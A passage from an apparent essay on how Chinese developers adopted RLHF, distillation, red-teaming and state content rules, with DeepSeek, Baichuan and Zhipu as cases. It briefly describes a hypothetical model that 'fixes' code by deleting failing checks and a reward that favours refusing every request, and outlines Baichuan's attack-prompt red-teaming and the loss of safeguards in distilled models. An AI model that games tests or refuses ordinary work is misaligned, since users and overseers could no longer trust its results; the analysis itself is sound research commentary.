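| ArenaHard: AI judge | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

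The small first round of SFT made the model much better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points. Reasoning training then recovered most of that loss and had little overall effect on the AI judges' ratings. In the last stage, the AlpacaEval score rose by 25 points and the ArenaHard score by 17, while the AIME score barely changed. These results suggest that preference rewards still mattered a great deal for ordinary requests.

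The ArenaHard gain is less impressive than it looks. DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's own format when prompting DeepSeek-V3 to judge answers, so the reward model learned a standard close to the test's. Not all of the improvement came from preferences, since the last stage also included 1,300 steps without preference rewards and the model's programming rating rose substantially too.

The finished model was popular with users. A week after its release, R1 shared first place with models from OpenAI and Google in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. Xiong and colleagues report that by January 27, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

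### Chinese practice in 2026

DeepSeek has since moved further from the original method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company trained a separate specialist model for each of several domains, such as mathematics and coding. Each specialist went through SFT and then GRPO with rewards suited to its domain. Programs checked the answers where possible.

For other tasks, DeepSeek dropped reward models that output a single number, noting that they would need a lot of human annotation. The policy itself now scores answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it to get better at both answering and judging. For a letter of condolence, the criteria might include naming the person who died and offering practical help. DeepSeek says this approach needs only a small set of human annotations and gives very robust scores.

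A judge model that can reason may well be harder to fool than a network that outputs one number. But a model that grades its own work may also miss its own faults. If it rates confident writing too highly, training could make its writing more confident without improving its judging. The remaining human annotations are therefore important, even though there are few of them.

DeepSeek also replaced the final stage of mixed reinforcement learning that it had used in earlier models. It now combines more than ten specialists in one model by on-policy distillation, in which the new model writes its own answers and learns from the specialists' probabilities for each token:

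loss = sum over specialists of wᵢ × KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

Here πᵢ is a specialist and wᵢ is its weight. If the new model gives a token in a proof a 20% chance and the mathematics specialist gives it 60%, training moves the new model's probability towards the specialist's. DeepSeek uses the KL divergence to bring the new model closer to better models, whereas InstructGPT's training used it to limit how far the policy moved from its starting point.

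| | InstructGPT (2022) | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | DeepSeek-V4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | PPO | GRPO | GRPO, then on-policy distillation |
| Answers a program can check | Reward model | Automatic checks | Automatic checks |
| Other answers | Reward model fitted to human comparisons | Reward models fitted to AI comparisons and safety labels | The policy as judge, with written criteria |

Zhipu's post-training has changed in some of the same ways. *GLM-5* (2026) lists reinforcement learning for reasoning, for general tasks and for agents that use tools over many steps, as well as on-policy distillation. All of them run on one training system, called slime. Alibaba, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, may divide the work differently between people, AI judges and checks. A company with a popular app has a reason to keep using human preferences, because it gets a steady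 supply of users' reactions.

The choice also depends on the product. The software company JetBrains used only automatic checks in reinforcement learning for its Mellum 2 model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in the training data had an unambiguous check, so the developers didn't need a reward model whose errors might overwhelm the training signal. A general chat assistant can't rely on checks alone, because programs can't verify the answers to some requests, such as writing a bedtime story.

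### How much comes from RLHF

The rewards used to train today's models in mathematics and programming derive little from RLHF. DeepSeek found a large set of useful tasks with a known score, and training on a known score is ordinary reinforcement learning. The 2017 researchers had developed their method for tasks that lack such a score. RLHF also did not introduce reinforcement learning to language models. Rafailov and colleagues describe RLHF for language models as combining two lines of research, one on training language models with reinforcement learning for various goals and the other on learning from human preferences.

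For writing and conversation, DeepSeek kept much more of the original method. R1's helpfulness reward model learned from pairs of answers, as InstructGPT's did. DeepSeek-V3 replaced the human annotator in comparing the answers, but the reward model used the comparisons in the same way. *DeepSeek-V4*'s written criteria are a bigger change because the score no longer comes from a network trained on comparisons.

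GRPO keeps the clipped objective of PPO, a general-purpose algorithm that became standard for language models through its use in RLHF. DeepSeek also loosened the clipping. InstructGPT set the clipping limit, ε, to 0.2, but the first round of reinforcement learning for R1 set it to 10, which allows a good token's probability to rise elevenfold in one update. Guo and colleagues found that a lower limit blocked learning from too many tokens, while a higher one could make training unstable.

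The KL penalty has weakened even more. R1-Zero used β = 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's value, although the two settings aren't directly comparable because the rewards and the form of the penalty differ. More importantly, DeepSeek replaced the frozen model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's drift but didn't tie the policy to the original model. PPO's penalty can also discourage long answers because it adds up over every token, whereas DeepSeek wanted the model to reason at length.

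Some researchers have dropped the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* leave it out to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it while using a rule-based check as the reward. Omitting it makes sense with such a check because a program that compares two numbers, unlike a reward model, works just as well on unusual solutions. But the penalty also kept the language natural, and R1-Zero's mixture of Chinese and English shows that a correct final answer doesn't guarantee readable reasoning.

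Much of the engineering carried over as well, so a team that had learned to run RLHF on a large model already knew much of what it needed to train a reasoning model. DeepSeek's training system for R1 has one module that generates answers, one that runs the reward model and the frozen reference model, one that performs automatic checks, and one that updates the policy. InstructGPT would have needed all of these except the checking module. DeepSeek's system can run PPO, GRPO or DPO. It generates answers on many chips at once, moves idle models out of the chips' memory and runs slow checks while other work continues. Generating answers had also been a bottleneck for Zhipu when it built its PPO system for ChatGLM.

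## Chat models made without reinforcement learning

DeepSeek replaced the parts of RLHF one at a time, but other developers had built chat models without any reinforcement learning. Most of them trained a base model to imitate suitable text, and some also had people rate the model's replies. If these models were nearly as good as InstructGPT or ChatGPT, Chinese companies could have managed without RLHF.

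### Old datasets as instructions

Google's FLAN and T0, a model from a research collaboration organised by the AI company Hugging Face, both appeared in 2021. The two teams took large existing labelled datasets for tasks such as translating sentences or sorting reviews, and wrote templates that turned them into instructions. A film review labelled "positive", for instance, might become a prompt containing the review and the question "Did this person like the film?", with the answer "Yes". Each team fine-tuned a language model on many such tasks, then tested it on kinds of task left out of the training. Fine-tuning also improved the model's performance on these, so it had learned something general about following instructions.

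This method lets a team produce a million examples without paying anyone to write answers. But the answers are only as good as those in the old datasets, and many are a single word or label. A model trained on them may be too brief for a user who wants advice or a story. This is probably one reason OpenAI's contractors preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 trained on either collection in nearly four out of five comparisons.

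### Choosing the best of several replies

Google described its conversational model LaMDA in early 2022, shortly before the InstructGPT paper came out. Crowdworkers talked to the model and rated its replies, for example on whether they made sense and were safe. Google fine-tuned LaMDA on conversations and also trained it to predict the ratings. For each user message, LaMDA generated several possible replies, discarded any with a low predicted safety rating and returned the best of the rest.

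The predicted ratings are used much like a reward model's scores, but choosing the best reply doesn't change how the model writes. Suppose a model produces a good reply 20% of the time. If it writes eight replies and always picks a good one when there is one, the user gets a good reply 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). The developer pays for eight replies to every message, whereas most of PPO's extra computation happens once, during training. Baidu's Diamante used a similar method later in 2022.

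LaMDA shows that a large company could build a conversational model from human ratings without reinforcement learning. It came too early for a comparison with ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether the result would have been as good.

### A thousand careful examples

The best evidence that an assistant needs very little post-training came from *LIMA* (2023), a project led by researchers at Meta. They fine-tuned a strong base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, less than a tenth of the number of prompts in InstructGPT's SFT stage, and used no preference training. Human raters usually judged LIMA's answers to be at least as good as those of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO, but they more often preferred GPT-4's answers to LIMA's.

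This is a striking result for a thousand examples, though it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because LIMA and text-davinci-003 had different base models. *LIMA* gives two reasons a company might want more than this method. Writing and selecting such examples takes a lot of mental effort, which is hard to scale up. The model was also less robust than a commercial product, and an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often lead to a weak answer.

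The second problem is easy to miss when a test includes each question only once. Suppose one model gives a weak answer 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. In a test of 100 questions, the difference is only eight answers. But over 20 messages, if the failures are independent, a user of the first model has an 88% chance of getting at least one weak answer, compared with 33% for the second. RLHF makes a model's own bad answers less likely, so it may improve reliability more than the quality of a typical answer.

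### Copying ChatGPT's answers

Other developers got their examples from OpenAI's models. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of Meta's Llama. They used text-davinci-003 to generate new instructions and answers from a small set of human-written examples, then fine-tuned Llama on the results. Within weeks, researchers at Berkeley and other universities released Vicuna, which they trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Both models were trained on tens of thousands of examples, and in their developers' first tests both came close to the OpenAI models they imitated.

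Chinese developers quickly did the same. BELLE, a project at the property company Lianjia, used OpenAI's models to generate instructions and answers in Chinese. Fudan University also trained MOSS on conversations generated by OpenAI's models.

The early results overstated how good these models were. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that imitation improved an open model's style, persona and ability to follow instructions, but did much less for its factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowdworkers had trouble noticing the difference, because a confident, well-organised answer looks good to someone who doesn't check it.

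Suppose ChatGPT has learned the date of an obscure treaty and the model imitating it hasn't. Training on ChatGPT's answer may teach the model that date. On other questions, however, the main effect is that the model gives exact dates in a confident tone, whether or not it has learned them. OpenAI had already noticed that answers written by people cause the same problem, because a good answer depends on what the model has learned.

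*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* concludes that a company can protect its lead by training a better base model, because imitation doesn't close that gap. But it also concludes that if two companies have equally good base models, one can easily copy the other's persona and behaviour without paying for expensive annotations. Zhipu, Baichuan and Alibaba were training their own base models, so ChatGPT's answers would have been more useful to them as training data as those models improved.

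Imitation can also pass on more ability when the training text includes the steps that led to an answer. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on reasoning written by R1, and they became much better at mathematics. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distillation brought large gains in coding, logical reasoning and tool use in the company's own research. The 2023 finding therefore applies better to that year's chat models than to today's reasoning models.

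### How imitation passes on RLHF

A developer who copies ChatGPT's answers doesn't run RLHF but does get some of its effects. Call the copied model the teacher and the new one the student. The student trains with the ordinary SFT loss:

loss = −average of log π_student(y|x), over answers y written by the teacher

This loss is lowest when the student gives every answer the same probability as the teacher does. If the teacher has been through RLHF, those probabilities already reflect its reward model. In the ideal case, RLHF has multiplied each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), as in the formula from Ziegler and colleagues. Here is an invented example with three kinds of reply to a question:

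| Reply | Before RLHF | exp(r/β) | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| More questions of the same kind | 50% | 1 | 8% |
| A one-line answer | 30% | 5 | 25% |
| A clear explanation | 20% | 20 | 67% |

The last column is the product of the other two, rescaled to add up to 100%. If a developer collects 1,000 replies from the finished teacher, about 667 will be clear explanations. A student trained on them will learn to give clear explanations about two-thirds of the time, even though the developer has no preference comparisons or reward model.

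The student also picks up the teacher's faults. A model that imitates ChatGPT, for example, will tend to be as wordy as ChatGPT.

A collection of the teacher's answers can't be used to score a new answer, so a developer who wants to keep improving the student has to return to the teacher. One way is to have the teacher judge the student's own answers and use the judgements as rewards. This comes closer to copying the reward model itself. It also avoids some of the problem with the treaty, because the student is rewarded or penalised for what it wrote. DeepSeek used its own V3 model in a similar way when it trained R1.

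Distillation doesn't copy safety measures outside the model either. Anthropic says that the safeguards against misusing Claude don't transfer to models distilled from it. Some of these safeguards are separate classifiers that block requests, so a collection of Claude's answers wouldn't contain them.

### Chinese chat models with SFT alone

Qwen is the clearest case of a Chinese assistant that didn't depend on RLHF. Alibaba's September 2023 report covers 7B and 14B chat models trained with SFT alone. Qwen-7B-Chat, the first open Qwen chat model, was released a month earlier and was probably trained the same way. SFT was enough to produce a usable chat model, but annotators preferred the 14B version that also had RLHF.

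Baichuan's first open chat model, from July 2023, probably had only SFT as well. The company described its RLHF procedure in September, with Baichuan 2. It is hard to measure the effect of RLHF by comparing the two generations, because Baichuan 2 also had a new base model. ChatGLM-6B doesn't belong in this group by Zhipu's account, since its release notes from March 2023 list RLHF among its training methods, though without details.

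On AlignBench, a test of Chinese, Zhipu's 32B model and DeepSeek's 67B model both beat GPT-3.5 with SFT alone, before any preference training. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 with RLHF, but a better base model and good example answers were evidently enough to overtake it on this test. The 20B InternLM2 passed GPT-3.5's score only after RLHF, though a different AI judge did the scoring.

The companies may still have needed other developers' RLHF. "SFT only" describes how a developer trained its own model, not where the example answers came from. If a model such as ChatGPT wrote some of them, OpenAI's reward model indirectly influenced the finished assistant. This could even happen by accident, since DeepSeek found many answers from OpenAI's models in the web pages it had used for pretraining.

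### What OpenAI and Anthropic allege

OpenAI began raising concerns about distillation privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. According to Just Security, OpenAI also said in the memo that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models. DeepSeek has answered part of this by saying that it didn't deliberately add synthetic text to its base model's pretraining data, but its statement doesn't cover post-training.

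Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted Claude's coding and tool-use abilities.

DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the total, but Anthropic says it had Claude grade answers against written criteria, so that Claude served as a reward model for reinforcement learning. If so, DeepSeek was copying Claude's judgements as well as its answers. It can't have collected many judgements, though. For R1's helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had queried its own V3 model four times about each pair of answers. At that rate, 150,000 exchanges would give at most 37,500 comparisons, about a sixth as many as Zhipu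 collected from people for ChatGLM, and DeepSeek allegedly used some of the exchanges for other purposes.

In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, as Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* recounts. By September it had raised its estimate and accused seven Chinese laboratories in all. Anthropic gave figures for five of them, over periods of very different lengths:

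| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (more than) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek ranks second rather than third by daily average, although its 14 days may have been unusually busy. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and that Zhipu and Xiaomi also used Claude to judge answers.

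The number of exchanges doesn't equal the number of training examples, since a single programming task can take dozens of exchanges. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers. If so, part of their traffic served customers, though the companies may have saved some of it for training. Zhipu allegedly used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

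OpenAI made a further accusation on September 30 in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, describing an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The company said it had seen 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days in July, and it linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no technical evidence for that link.

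### The replies

The US government took the companies' side. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, of model distillation, and said firms in China had been targeting American models since at least late 2024. China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The ministry also argued that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports.

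DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't responded publicly to Anthropic's February allegations when TechInformed covered them in *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June allegations in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime too.

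Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models. It objects to fake accounts and breaches of its terms, and the ministry's point that the technique is neutral doesn't address either.

It is harder for outsiders to judge whether the accusations are true. In February Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases from industry partners who had seen the same activity on their own platforms. It said the request metadata in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. That is more specific than OpenAI's statement about Moonshot, but the underlying records aren't public. Both companies compete with the ones they accuse, and Anthropic uses the allegations to argue for the limits on chip exports to China that it has long supported. I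 think large-scale copying probably took place, because the accounts are detailed and come from two companies that compete with each other, but I'm less confident in the exact totals.

Even accurate totals wouldn't show how much the Chinese models gained. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers made a similar objection to American claims about that model. They cited a lack of evidence that it was distilled, and some pointed to its technical innovations.

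### If answers mattered more than papers

If Chinese developers learned to build assistants mostly from ChatGPT's answers and only a little from OpenAI's papers, keeping the InstructGPT paper secret would have done little to slow them once ChatGPT was on the market. Safety research would still deserve some of the credit for their assistants, because RLHF had shaped ChatGPT's answers. But it couldn't deserve a larger share than it does for ChatGPT, which also depended heavily on its base model and SFT. LIMA suggests that a company could also have written enough good examples itself, if it was willing to accept a less reliable assistant.

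The idea that Chinese developers copied ChatGPT fits BELLE and MOSS well, but it doesn't fit the large companies' own accounts. Zhipu, Alibaba and Baichuan paid annotators to compare answers and ran PPO with formulas from the papers. They probably wouldn't have done this if copying ChatGPT had given them everything they wanted. Some of these companies' SFT data could still have come from ChatGPT, but we don't know how much.

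The recent allegations don't help much with that question, because they mostly concern coding, tool use and long reasoning, and because Chinese companies had already been offering chat assistants for well over a year by late 2024.

A company can restrict access to its model's answers, though it can't withdraw a paper people have already read. Anthropic said in October that, according to early results, its new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data, EconoTimes reports. That would seriously hinder a developer who needs millions of examples of difficult reasoning, but it would hardly affect one who only wants to copy a chat style. Even a 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges, far more than the 1,000 examples LIMA used.

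## Safety training and content rules in China

Chinese companies had to do some safety training of their own, partly for legal reasons, in addition to whatever they took from OpenAI and Anthropic. Even a company that copied ChatGPT's answers needed its assistant to avoid some subjects that an American assistant would discuss freely.

### Attacking Baichuan 2

Yang and colleagues worked on the safety of Baichuan 2 at every stage of training. They filtered violence, pornography and hate speech out of the pretraining data. They also collected several million web pages on subjects such as law, policy and "traditional virtues" from reputable Chinese and English sites, and showed these to the model more often than other pages.

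During Baichuan's post-training, ten experts with a background in internet security wrote the first attack prompts, using a scheme with 6 types of attack and more than 100 narrow categories of safety values. The team based the answers on relevant passages from the pretraining data, which gave about 1,000 examples for a first round of training. The experts then guided 50 outsourced annotators, who tried to make the resulting model misbehave and produced 200,000 attack prompts. Baichuan generated answers to these at varying levels of safety, which suits preference training because it requires bad answers as well as good ones.

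Baichuan began the reinforcement stage with DPO, which needed only a little annotated data to fix specific weaknesses. It then ran PPO with a reward model that combined helpfulness and harmlessness. A model rewarded only for harmlessness could maximise its reward by refusing every request.

### Baichuan's own test

To measure the result, Baichuan wrote a test modelled on BeaverTails, the Peking University safety dataset. Annotators wrote 1,400 prompts in seven categories, and Baichuan used a language model to expand them to 70,000. These are the shares of answers that passed for three chat models with 13B parameters:

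| Category | Baichuan 2 | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive topics | 87.1% | 53.4% | 61.0% |
| Discrimination | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| Insults and profanity | 99.1% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Illegal or unethical content | 98.4% | 97.3% | 98.3% |
| Physical health | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Mental health | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Finances and privacy | 98.1% | 97.8% | 98.5% |

Sensitive topics account for more than 90% of Baichuan's lead over Llama 2. On the other six categories, Baichuan averages 99.1% and Llama 2 averages 98.7%.

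The "sensitive topics" category mixes racial hatred, international politics, legal loopholes and relations between people and AI. Its prompts include a request for a list of zombie bioweapons and questions about whether the model supports "hegemonism" and whether humans or AI are smarter. Many of Llama 2's failures here may have been opinions that Baichuan didn't want, or Chinese political terms that it handled badly because Meta had trained it mostly on English. Its 53.4% therefore doesn't mean that it gave dangerous answers nearly half the time.

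Baichuan wrote the questions and set the standard for a good answer, and it had trained its own model with similar standards in mind. The 70,000 prompts are less varied than their number suggests, because about 50 were generated from each human-written prompt. The result is decent evidence that Baichuan 2 had learned Baichuan's rules for sensitive subjects, but weak evidence that it was generally safer than Llama 2.

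It also isn't clear how much of this came from RLHF. A separate comparison of the model before and after safety training found that harmlessness improved substantially, but it didn't distinguish the effects of PPO and DPO. Vicuna, which had only imitated ChatGPT conversations, did as well as Llama 2 outside the sensitive topics, so a model can evidently learn most ordinary refusals by imitation.

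### One preference or two

Zhipu included safety in its ordinary comparisons. Hou and colleagues told annotators to make a single choice based on both helpfulness and whether an answer contained harmful or toxic content, or content that could "potentially provoke controversy". Controversy covers much more than harm, so annotators might choose a vague answer about a disputed historical event over a frank and accurate one, and the reward model would learn to score vague answers higher on such topics. The instruction in Zhipu's report doesn't mention politics, but a Chinese annotator would probably have read it as covering politics.

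Researchers at Peking University were trying to keep the two goals separate. Their BeaverTails dataset contains more than 330,000 question-answer pairs, which annotators labelled for 14 kinds of harm, and it has separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The university's *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), some of whose authors had also worked on Baichuan 2, used such comparisons to train an ordinary reward model, R, and a cost model, C, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Annotators also label each answer as safe or unsafe, which gives the cost a meaningful zero point that comparisons alone can't provide.

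The policy then has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost below a limit. In practice, PPO maximises the average of:

R(x, y) − λ × C(x, y)

λ is the weight on the cost, which is subtracted from the reward. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a polite refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With λ = 0.5, the harmful answer scores higher, 2 to 1.5. With λ = 1, the refusal scores higher, 2 to 1. Because this method adjusts the balance during training, a team doesn't have to guess it in advance, as it would with one combined reward. However, the limit applies to the average, so training can meet it even if a few answers are very harmful.

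RLHF clearly kept its safety purpose in this group's work in China. The group published its data and methods for other safety researchers to use, as Anthropic had done, and changed RLHF to serve that purpose better.

### What the rules require

Companies also had a legal motive. China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023, three weeks before Baichuan 2 came out. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research that stays out of public use. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values", a phrase that also appears in the *Cheems* annotation guidelines. It prohibits content that incites subversion of state power, endangers national security, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content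 must stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem, for example by training the model further, and report it to the authorities.

The April 2023 draft was stricter about training. It would have required providers to filter prohibited content and, within three months, retrain the model so that it couldn't produce the same kind of content again.

The Interim Measures don't include criteria for judging whether a model is good enough. TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, filled in much of the detail in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Providers assess their services against this document and submit the results when they register with the authorities. It lists 31 safety risks, including bias, the disclosure of personal information and copyright infringement, and has rules on how to answer questions about China's political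 system and history. Providers that find a safety problem in a running service must improve the model through "targeted instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning".

Two years after the InstructGPT paper, an official Chinese document instructed companies to use reinforcement learning for safety. Baichuan, Zhipu and Alibaba's cloud division helped draft it. All three were already using RLHF, so they may simply have been writing down their existing practice.

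A fuller national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect in November 2025. DeepSeek and MiniMax were among its drafters. At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must be free of all 31 risks. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to elicit illegal content, and answer all others. Annotators need training in the relevant law, and at least one reviewer must approve every piece of safety data. For training, the standard suggests a bank of test questions and "safety fine-tuning", but it doesn't single out reinforcement learning as the 2024 document did.

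The website Tech Jack Solutions classes the standard as recommended rather than mandatory. But it is meant to support registration, so companies that want to launch a chatbot have good reason to follow it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

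### Filters, examples and preferences

A company can control what its chatbot says without RLHF. The cheapest way is a filter that checks the user's message or the model's answer against a list of forbidden terms. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the 2025 standard calls for a list of at least 10,000 terms. A filter can also be updated quickly. A company can block a name on the same day it becomes sensitive, while a PPO run on ChatGLM took two to three days, not counting annotation.

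But a company can't meet these rules with a filter alone. Both documents define "model-generated content" as the model's raw output, before any further processing, and the 90% requirement applies to that content. Suppose a model gives risky answers to 20% of the test questions and a filter removes nine-tenths of them. Users would see a risky answer only 2% of the time, but the model would still fail because only 80% of its raw output is acceptable, so the company would have to change the model itself.

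A filter can also block requests that the model is required to answer. For example, one of Baichuan's test prompts asks the model to forge a résumé. A filter that blocks the word "résumé" would stop this request, but it would also stop honest requests for help with a résumé.

SFT can change the model and might well be enough to reach 90%. The developer collects a few thousand harmful requests, writes a good refusal for each and adds them to the example answers. Requests near the boundary between harmful and harmless are harder to handle. A model that has seen many refusals may learn to refuse anything about forgery, including a museum visitor's question about how experts spot a forged painting. Adding examples of harmless questions like this one, with helpful answers, reduces the problem, but someone has to think of them.

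With RLHF, the policy makes these mistakes itself during training. If it refuses the question about paintings and the reward model has learned that people prefer an answer, the refusal gets a low score. An explanation of how to forge a hospital's seal gets a low score too. Anthropic described this conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in 2022, and the Chinese standard requires both. A company that must meet the standard would find RLHF attractive even without an interest in alignment, especially since PPO had improved the Fudan team's models most on harmful requests. RLHF works the same way whatever the annotators' guidelines forbid, so the same code can train a model not to help with a bank robbery or not to discuss a political party.

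The rules can't explain why Chinese companies started using RLHF, because Zhipu listed it among ChatGLM-6B's training methods in March 2023, before even the draft measures were published. Companies could have anticipated the new rules, since Chinese internet companies had been subject to content rules for years, including an official list of 11 kinds of illegal and 9 kinds of "unhealthy" information. Competition with ChatGPT still seems the likelier reason they started, though the rules gave them a reason to continue and to pay for the annotators.

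### Tests that nobody outside sees

If Chinese developers had taken on the safety researchers' habits along with their method, they would probably publish safety results. Few do. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a Reuters report on a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It covers 857 models that nine companies, among them Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026:

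| | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The companies may have tested many of the 813 releases privately. Those that registered a service under the Interim Measures had to assess it and give the report to the authorities, so officials have probably seen many test results that the public hasn't. The count also treats every release alike, though a small variant of an existing model hardly needs its own safety report. Still, nine results at launch in almost six years is very few, even if only one release in ten was important. The figures don't include American companies, so they can't show how much the two countries differ.

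Private reports are enough for a regulator who wants to know whether a chatbot will embarrass the government, but they are much less useful to other researchers, who can't check the results or learn from the failures. Anthropic wanted researchers to be able to do both when it released its comparisons.

### Bad requests and wrong goals

Nearly all of this safety work deals with what a model says in response to harmful requests. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues were worried about failures that involve no malicious user, such as a robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object.

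Training can solve one of these problems without solving the other. A model that forges a résumé on request is doing what its user intends, so it has the right goal in the 2017 sense but fails Baichuan's test. Another model might refuse every prompt in that test, then "fix" a customer's program by deleting the checks it was failing. It would score 100% and still have the fault that the 2017 researchers wanted to prevent. Baichuan's test comes closest to their subject with a question about whether humans or AI are smarter, but that question concerns the model's opinion of AI, not its behaviour.

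By the time Zhipu and Baichuan read OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers, "safety" in a chat model already largely meant refusing harmful requests, so Chinese companies didn't introduce this change of emphasis. Refusing harmful requests was also the part of safety that the Chinese government cared about.

The older concern also reached China, but it had less effect on products. A month after the Baichuan 2 report, Jiaming Ji and other Peking University researchers who had worked on the model published a long survey of AI alignment that discusses deception and power-seeking by AI systems. TC260 also tells providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive people or to copy or modify itself. The warning is part of one sentence in the document's general provisions, while the requirements for training data, annotators and model outputs run to several pages.

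## Whether the method would have arrived without safety researchers

A Chinese company that used RLHF in 2023 owed something to the people who developed it, and how much depends on how long it would have waited for the method without them. Researchers who worry about dangerous AI have argued since January 2023, when Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, about whether RLHF and ChatGPT's success brought the danger closer. They said little about China, but much of their evidence is relevant to the Chinese companies.

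### Christiano's defence

Christiano meant RLHF as groundwork for studying how AI systems could help people judge answers that are too hard to judge alone. Those methods also need a reward learned from a person whose time is expensive. His critics thought he had made AI products more useful and so drawn money into dangerous research.

He replied that RLHF didn't yet matter much to AI companies' profits, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and cruder tricks could fix many obvious faults. RLHF would matter more as models improved, but by then more people would have a reason to build it. So he thought inventing it early had sped up AI development very little, since somebody else would have invented it by the time it became valuable.

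Christiano thought Schulman in particular would obviously have built RLHF or something equally good. Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. If RLHF had never arrived, Christiano thought, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well.

In a footnote he added much later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He called these figures wild guesses, though they are consistent with each other, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

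He recalled that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, and many alignment researchers agreed. This weakens his argument, because other people probably weren't about to do it in 2017 and would have had to change their minds later without seeing his results. That is plausible, because GPT-3 gave companies a product worth improving, but it isn't obvious.

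### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the post appeared, replied in the comments. He called RLHF approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which overlooks SFT and the newer base model. His argument about timing was better. He wrote that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which helps his case. He excluded Anthropic from this comparison because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

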